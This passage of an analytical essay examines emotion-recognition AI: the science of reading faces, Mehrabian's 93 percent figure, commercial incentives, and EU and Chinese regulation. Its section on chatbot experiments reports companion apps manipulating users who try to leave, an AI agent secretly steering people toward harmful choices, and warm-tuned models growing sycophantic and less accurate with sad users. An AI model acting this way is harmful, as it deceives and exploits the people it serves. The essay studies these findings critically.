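Culture also affects how people name expressions. Many older studies gave people a photograph and a short list of emotion words to choose from, which raises agreement. When offered other words, people call a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled". Barrett and colleagues describe a study in which the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, could use any words they liked. They called a smiling face happy 44 percent of the time and a scowling face angry 65 percent of the time, but also used "angry" for frowning and gasping faces. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpreted a wide-eyed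 gasp, which Western psychologists call fear, as a threat.

However, people in several small-scale societies could tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones. Affectiva's valence score makes only that distinction, so it has better support than the company's scores for particular emotions, but it still describes only how a face looks.

### The 93 percent figure

El Kaliouby's claim that 93 percent of communication is nonverbal makes the face seem far more informative than the research suggests. She was still using it in 2026, in her South by Southwest conversation with Masters of Scale. The number comes from two experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian and his colleagues published in 1967.

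In one, people listened to single words such as "honey", "maybe" and "brute", spoken in tones that did or didn't fit the meaning, and judged the speaker's attitude. The tone influenced them much more than the word. In the other, people heard the word "maybe" in different tones while looking at photographs of faces, and the face counted for about one and a half times as much as the voice. Mehrabian then combined the results:

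perceived liking = 0.07 × (words) + 0.38 × (tone of voice) + 0.55 × (face)

The last two weights add up to 93 percent. They describe how people guess whether a speaker likes or dislikes something when the speaker says only one word and the signals may conflict. Nobody in the experiments had a conversation or read a message, and a single "maybe" could hardly have carried much of the meaning. Mehrabian later warned that the formula applies only when people are talking about their feelings or attitudes.

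The experiments also measured observers' impressions and did not check what the speakers felt, so even within its proper limits the figure can't show that faces reveal feelings. In 2026 el Kaliouby included gestures and posture in the 93 percent, although Mehrabian's participants saw only photographs of faces. When ChatGPT advised her not to send the letter to her ex-boyfriend, it had only her words, which by her figure carry 7 percent of the signal.

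### Voice, context and narrower targets

El Kaliouby concedes much of the objection. She said on the podcast that turning a lip-corner pull into an emotion word is harder than detecting it, and that the science is "less well understood". When Sam Altman of OpenAI worried there about machines exposing people's private reactions, she replied that she could detect a nod or a smile but had "no idea what's going on in your head". That reply is hard to reconcile with a product that reports joy, fear and contempt.

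Her more constructive reply is to add signals. By 2019 Affectiva was also analysing how fast, loudly and monotonously people spoke. General-purpose AI models can now process pictures, speech and text together, so a machine could use the information that the woman in the photograph has just won a tennis match. Adding such information addresses Barrett's complaint about context more directly than any improvement in reading faces.

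Adding more signals doesn't remove the need for the right ground truth. A model trained on observers' labels could match every one and still repeat the observers' mistakes. *This sticker reads emotions (even the ones you try to hide)* (DeGeurin, 2025) describes a stretchy patch from Penn State University that tracks small physical changes, and its inventors believe it can detect emotions behind a poker face. But Barrett and colleagues note that although single studies often find bodily patterns that separate one emotion from another, the patterns differ from study to study, even when the methods are the same.

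Expressions can be more informative when averaged across many people than when read from one face. *Researchers Use AI Facial Tracking To Spot Unhappy Marriages* (Prada, 2026) reports that researchers used AI to find subtle patterns in married couples' expressions linked to how happy they were together. Such a link can be real across many couples but too weak to show whether a particular wife is unhappy. Affectiva's advertising tests also benefit from averaging, because errors that differ at random from viewer to viewer partly cancel out. A car or tutor that is meant to respond to its user's feelings lacks this advantage because it has only that person's face to read.

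The safest course is to detect something other than emotion, such as drowsiness. Researchers can check a drowsiness warning against whether the driver then nods off or drifts out of the lane.

### Crawford and Microsoft

In April 2021 Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, called in the journal *Nature* for governments to regulate emotion recognition. She made the case to a wider audience in *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion* (Crawford, 2021). Its headline summary was that there is "no good evidence that facial expressions reveal a person's feelings". That claim goes further than the 2019 review, which found a real but weak connection. But a weak connection is still a poor basis for decisions about individuals, which is enough to support her argument.

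Microsoft's website once said that the emotions its software detected were "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". But in June 2022 the company announced that it would withdraw emotion inference from its face-analysis service. It cited privacy concerns, the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, and doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and groups.

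It made an exception for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. El Kaliouby had proposed much the same use in 2015. The objection largely does not apply to this use, because a blind person who wants to know what a sighted person would see needs the software to match observers' impressions, not to detect what anyone feels.

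## The objection that reading emotions helps whoever controls the machine

Even if software could reliably tell when someone was stressed, lonely or bored, El Kaliouby's argument would still depend on the machine using that knowledge for the person's good. Better sensing helps a system pursue whatever goal it has. By a standard result in decision theory, free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected payoff, because the decision-maker can always ignore it, but this guarantee doesn't extend to anyone else. When an app reads its user, the decision-maker is in effect the company that set the app's goal, and the user can count on benefiting only where that goal matches their own.

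Sinan Aral, a professor at MIT's business school, raised this objection when he interviewed el Kaliouby in 2026. In the Masters of Scale recording, he warned that AI gets riskier as it understands feelings better, because its objectives may not match the user's. He was also annoyed that in 20 years companies had found no business model more creative than engagement, which means making money from the time and attention people give a product. A company with that model could use a boredom detector, mainly to keep bored people from leaving.

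It isn't always obvious how to serve users, because people can want things they would rather not want. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, gave Should This Exist? the example of someone who wants to go to the gym and doesn't "want to want Oreos at midnight". He thought well-placed advertising, adjusted through constant feedback, could make people want whatever the advertiser chose. An emotion reader would supply more of that feedback at the moments when people often crave things they would rather not want.

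On the same podcast, Sam Altman's worry was about people's right to their own thoughts, not about selling. He imagined software catching a flash of anger that someone hadn't noticed, had got over, and hadn't acted on. That person could then get into trouble for it. El Kaliouby herself gave the example of an autocratic government treating a smirk at the leader's message as a sign of doubt. Inaccurate software would be little protection, since an official who trusted it could punish someone for a smirk that meant nothing.

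### A snack offer timed to stress

A sensor can change what is worth selling, as an invented example shows. A user is stressed on half of evenings, and an app can offer them a snack. They accept 60 percent of offers when stressed and 10 percent when calm. Each sale earns the seller 1, and each offer costs 0.4, accepted or not.

| Evening | Chance of a sale | Seller's average profit per offer |
|---|---|---|
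| Stressed | 60% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 |
| Calm | 10% | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.30 |

A seller who can't tell which evenings the user is stressed loses 0.05 an evening on average by making an offer every time, so a sensible one makes no offers. A seller with a perfect stress detector makes offers only on the stressed evenings and earns an average of 0.10 an evening. The user now buys about two snacks a week, all of them while stressed. If they were trying to stop eating under stress, the detector has made them worse off, although nobody lied to them or hid the price.

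This isn't necessarily manipulation. Someone may be glad of a snack after a bad day, and then both sides gain. Ito's distinction suggests testing whether the user would agree, when calm, to receive offers at such moments.

The fridge in el Kaliouby's TED talk, which would lock in response to stress, could use the same detector as the snack seller. An owner who had chosen the lock would be using the machine to hold to their considered wishes despite their cravings, while the snack seller uses it to profit from those cravings.

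El Kaliouby once had something similar to the seller in mind, according to *The future of machines with feelings*, a Maclean's humour column that draws on a New Yorker profile of her. It quotes the phrase "monetize those moments" and gives her example of Kleenex sending a coupon when a phone senses that its owner is sad. This is the same method the seller uses, though a tissue coupon is harmless and might even be welcome. The column also mentions a patent filing for a cash machine that would judge whether a customer was relaxed enough to be receptive to advertising.

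### Why a weak detector is enough

The doubts about whether faces reveal feelings might seem to make this objection less pressing. They do so only partly, because the seller doesn't need to be right about any particular evening. Suppose the detector reports stress on 60 percent of stressed evenings and, wrongly, on 30 percent of calm ones. It is right 65 percent of the time, which is poor when a coin toss would get 50. The seller still makes money:

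profit per evening = (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.20) − (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.30) = 0.015

That is very little from one user, but it adds up to 15,000 an evening from a million users. At these prices, the seller profits if the detector reports stress more than 1.5 times as often on stressed evenings as on calm ones.

The fridge would do much worse with this detector. It would lock its owner out on three calm evenings in ten and stay open on four stressed evenings in ten, and the owner would probably soon unplug it. A seller can treat mistakes as a cost of business, but when a product meant to help someone makes mistakes, that person suffers the consequences. So moderately accurate software may be good enough for selling things well before it is good enough for helping people.

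Research by Affectiva's founders shows how much averages can add. For *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent*, McDuff, el Kaliouby, Picard and colleagues recruited 1,223 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Each watched ten of 170 advertisements in front of a webcam, so about 72 people saw each one. Viewers rated how much they liked each advertisement. They also said how likely they were to buy the brand, first in a survey three days earlier and again at the end.

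The software detected little in individual faces. It found no expression in 82.8 percent of the frames in which it detected a face, and none at any point in nearly half of the recordings. The researchers then averaged the scores of everyone who watched an advertisement and used the averages to predict whether it would be above or below the median for liking and for change in purchase intent. For liking, the area under the ROC curve was 0.78 from faces alone, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Adding the product category and country raised it to 0.84. For change in purchase intent, it was 0.76 from faces alone, and the best model classified about 71 percent of the advertisements correctly.

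Across the advertisements, liking and the change in purchase intent were almost uncorrelated (0.07), so an advertiser who used the software to pick whatever raised purchase intent would not be selecting for what viewers enjoyed. The analysis also suggested that an advertisement is more effective when the brand appears just before the peak of smiling, which is useful to the advertiser but has no obvious benefit for the viewer.

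Purchase intent is only what people say they will buy, and a company can compare advertisements by clicks or sales without filming anyone. Choosing a better commercial for everybody is also very different from exploiting one person who is having a bad evening. But McDuff and colleagues made commercially useful predictions from readings too sparse to reveal much about a single viewer.

### Experiments with chatbots

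The most direct experiments on AI and manipulation are recent and used text chatbots. None used a camera or microphone to detect feelings, so they are better evidence about how a system pursues its goal than about what emotion sensing adds.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user in 1,200 short conversations across six popular apps. After four exchanges the simulated user said it was leaving, and two of the researchers judged the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies were manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some role-played grabbing the user by the arm. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz and 13.5 percent for Chai. The sixth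 app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and unlike the others it sold no premium extras. Its result fits the idea that the goal matters more than the technology, although one app is thin evidence.

The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, send a goodbye and receive a randomly chosen reply. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. People who got a polite farewell sent 0.23 more messages on average, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60. Anger helped explain the extra messages after every kind of manipulative reply, as did curiosity after the "one more thing" reply. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra messages after any of the manipulative replies. The researchers also read 250 conversations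 in which people had kept chatting after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

The only trigger was a typed goodbye, with no affect detection. A system that could also detect which users were lonely that night might choose a more effective reply, but De Freitas and colleagues didn't test this.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a system that uses emotions against people. The researchers gave 233 people hypothetical problems involving either purchases or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns and rated them again. One agent was meant to help. Another had a secret scoring system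 that awarded 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and nothing for the good one.

On the emotional problems, 42 percent of people moved to a harmful option with the manipulative agent and 13 percent with the neutral one. On purchases, about 60 percent did so with the manipulative agent. For the neutral agent, the paper reports 36 percent in the abstract and 28 percent in the results, but the gap is large either way. A third agent, which had the same secret goal and a list of established manipulation tactics, was no more effective. Few people noticed anything wrong. On the emotional problems, 86 percent of those with the manipulative agent called it helpful, compared with 87 percent for the neutral one.

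The researchers gave all the agents the participants' personality traits, taken from a questionnaire. They also told the manipulative agents to reason about the person's emotions and weak points, a kind of affect detection based on guessing from typed conversation. Every agent with the secret goal received this instruction, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning about emotions made the manipulation more effective.

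A machine can also fail a sad user when nobody intends to exploit them. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five language models, the programs behind chatbots, on conversations rewritten to sound warmer. They then asked the original and warm versions the same factual and medical questions. The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user also said they were sad, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap. The researchers also retrained three of the models to sound cold, and these stayed about as accurate as before or improved, so retraining alone doesn't explain the errors.

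The researchers stated the users' feelings in the questions, so the models didn't have to infer them from a face or voice. The models are also old. Still, the result fits poorly with el Kaliouby's idea of a considerate machine, because accuracy dropped most for sad users, who most needed reliable help. ChatGPT's advice about her letter was useful because it contradicted her.

### El Kaliouby's replies

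El Kaliouby accepts that emotion data could be used to manipulate people. Her most general reply, on Should This Exist?, is that every technology is neutral and what matters is how people decide to use it. But the objection rests on much the same idea, that a detector can be used for any goal, and the people whose faces it reads usually don't decide how it is used. Caterina Fake remarked that the less ethical use is sometimes the more lucrative one.

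She also said that companies already use people's data to target advertisements. That's true, but it doesn't show that emotion sensing would add nothing. In the snack example, the seller has no business without the detector.

Consent is her more practical safeguard. PBS reports that Affectiva's licence required its partners to get users' explicit consent before deploying the software. Many people refuse when they have a real choice. In the advertising study, only 49 percent of the people with a working webcam agreed to be recorded, even though the survey paid about $8. Explicit consent would prevent secret readings, including many of those Altman feared. It protects people less once they have agreed, because a user who accepts "personalised offers" hasn't necessarily agreed to receive them when their resistance is lowest. An employee also may not feel free to refuse when their boss asks.

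El Kaliouby's best evidence of good faith is the money Affectiva turned down. In 2011, when the company was a couple of months from shutting down, it refused about $40 million from the investment arm of an intelligence agency, which wanted the software mainly for surveillance and lie detection. She told Masters of Scale that Affectiva also declined political work such as polling, because it would be too easy to use the software to manipulate voters.

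Those refusals were costly and look sincere, but a founder can decide only what her own company does, and only until she sells it, as el Kaliouby did. Ito pointed out that once people know something can be done, someone else may do what the inventor won't, and el Kaliouby agreed that it is really hard to "uninvent" a technology. The refusals also concerned governments and politics, while the snack seller is an ordinary business of the kind Affectiva was founded to supply.

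As an investor, she now says she looks for founders who are "almost self-regulating" and build in their own safeguards against manipulation. That may work for the companies she picks, although SynthPop doesn't tell insurers that its caller is a machine. Competition is a bigger problem. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a farewell from a fictional app and asked how they would react. Clingy or coercive replies made people more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply, which had kept people chatting longest, had neither effect. A founder who stops using it loses engagement, and customers may not reward the decision.

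Users have some defence if they notice the manipulation. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), the announcement of a talk on the research, says that curiosity has less effect on people who perceive an intent to manipulate them.

### The law in Europe and China

El Kaliouby said she turned governments down partly because of the lack of regulation. The European Union and China have since made rules that affect emotion-reading machines, but their approaches are nearly opposite.

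Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites both the weak scientific basis for these systems and the imbalance of power in those settings. Fatigue doesn't count as an emotion under the Act, so a system that warns drowsy lorry drivers is allowed. One of el Kaliouby's favourite examples of humane technology is a tutor that detects frustration through a webcam, but a school that used it for that purpose would probably be breaking the law.

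A separate ban covers manipulation in any setting, but only if the system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The system must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act also requires disclosure. Companion apps and other chatbots in the EU were due to start telling users that they aren't talking to a human on 2 August 2026, as Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. Organisations that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. That duty, too, applies only to biometric data, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that infers sadness from typed words, and it wouldn't have covered the chatbots in any of the three experiments.

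China's rules on humanlike AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. According to the law firm summary *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026), providers may not induce emotional dependence or use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They must also let users leave promptly, without prolonging the conversation to keep them, which would rule out the farewell tactics.

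The Chinese rules also seem to require some affect detection. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an earlier draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the product. The final version requires providers to respond with calming content when a user shows extreme emotions, display reminders when a user seems addicted, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if someone's life is at risk. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) describes detecting distress as a requirement, and providers could hardly respond to distress without detecting it. Text would often be enough to detect it, so the rules don't require cameras.

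This is the protective use of emotion reading that el Kaliouby has long wanted, but it requires companies to watch their users' conversations for signs of distress. A company could use the same signs to identify the users most attached to its product. The rules restrict both sharing conversations with outsiders and training models on sensitive personal information from those conversations. Preventing misuse within the company would depend on the ban on manipulation. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, although regulators can also order a provider to stop the service.

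China's rules exclude work assistants, educational services and customer service, so they don't cover work and education, the two settings where the EU bans emotion inference. The snack seller would largely fall outside both laws. It isn't an employer, a school or a companion, and two unwanted snacks a week hardly amount to significant harm. The EU also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or social or economic situation, which doesn't include a stressful day. If the app read faces, the AI Act would require the seller to tell users, but the notice might not reveal that the app was waiting for them to feel stressed.
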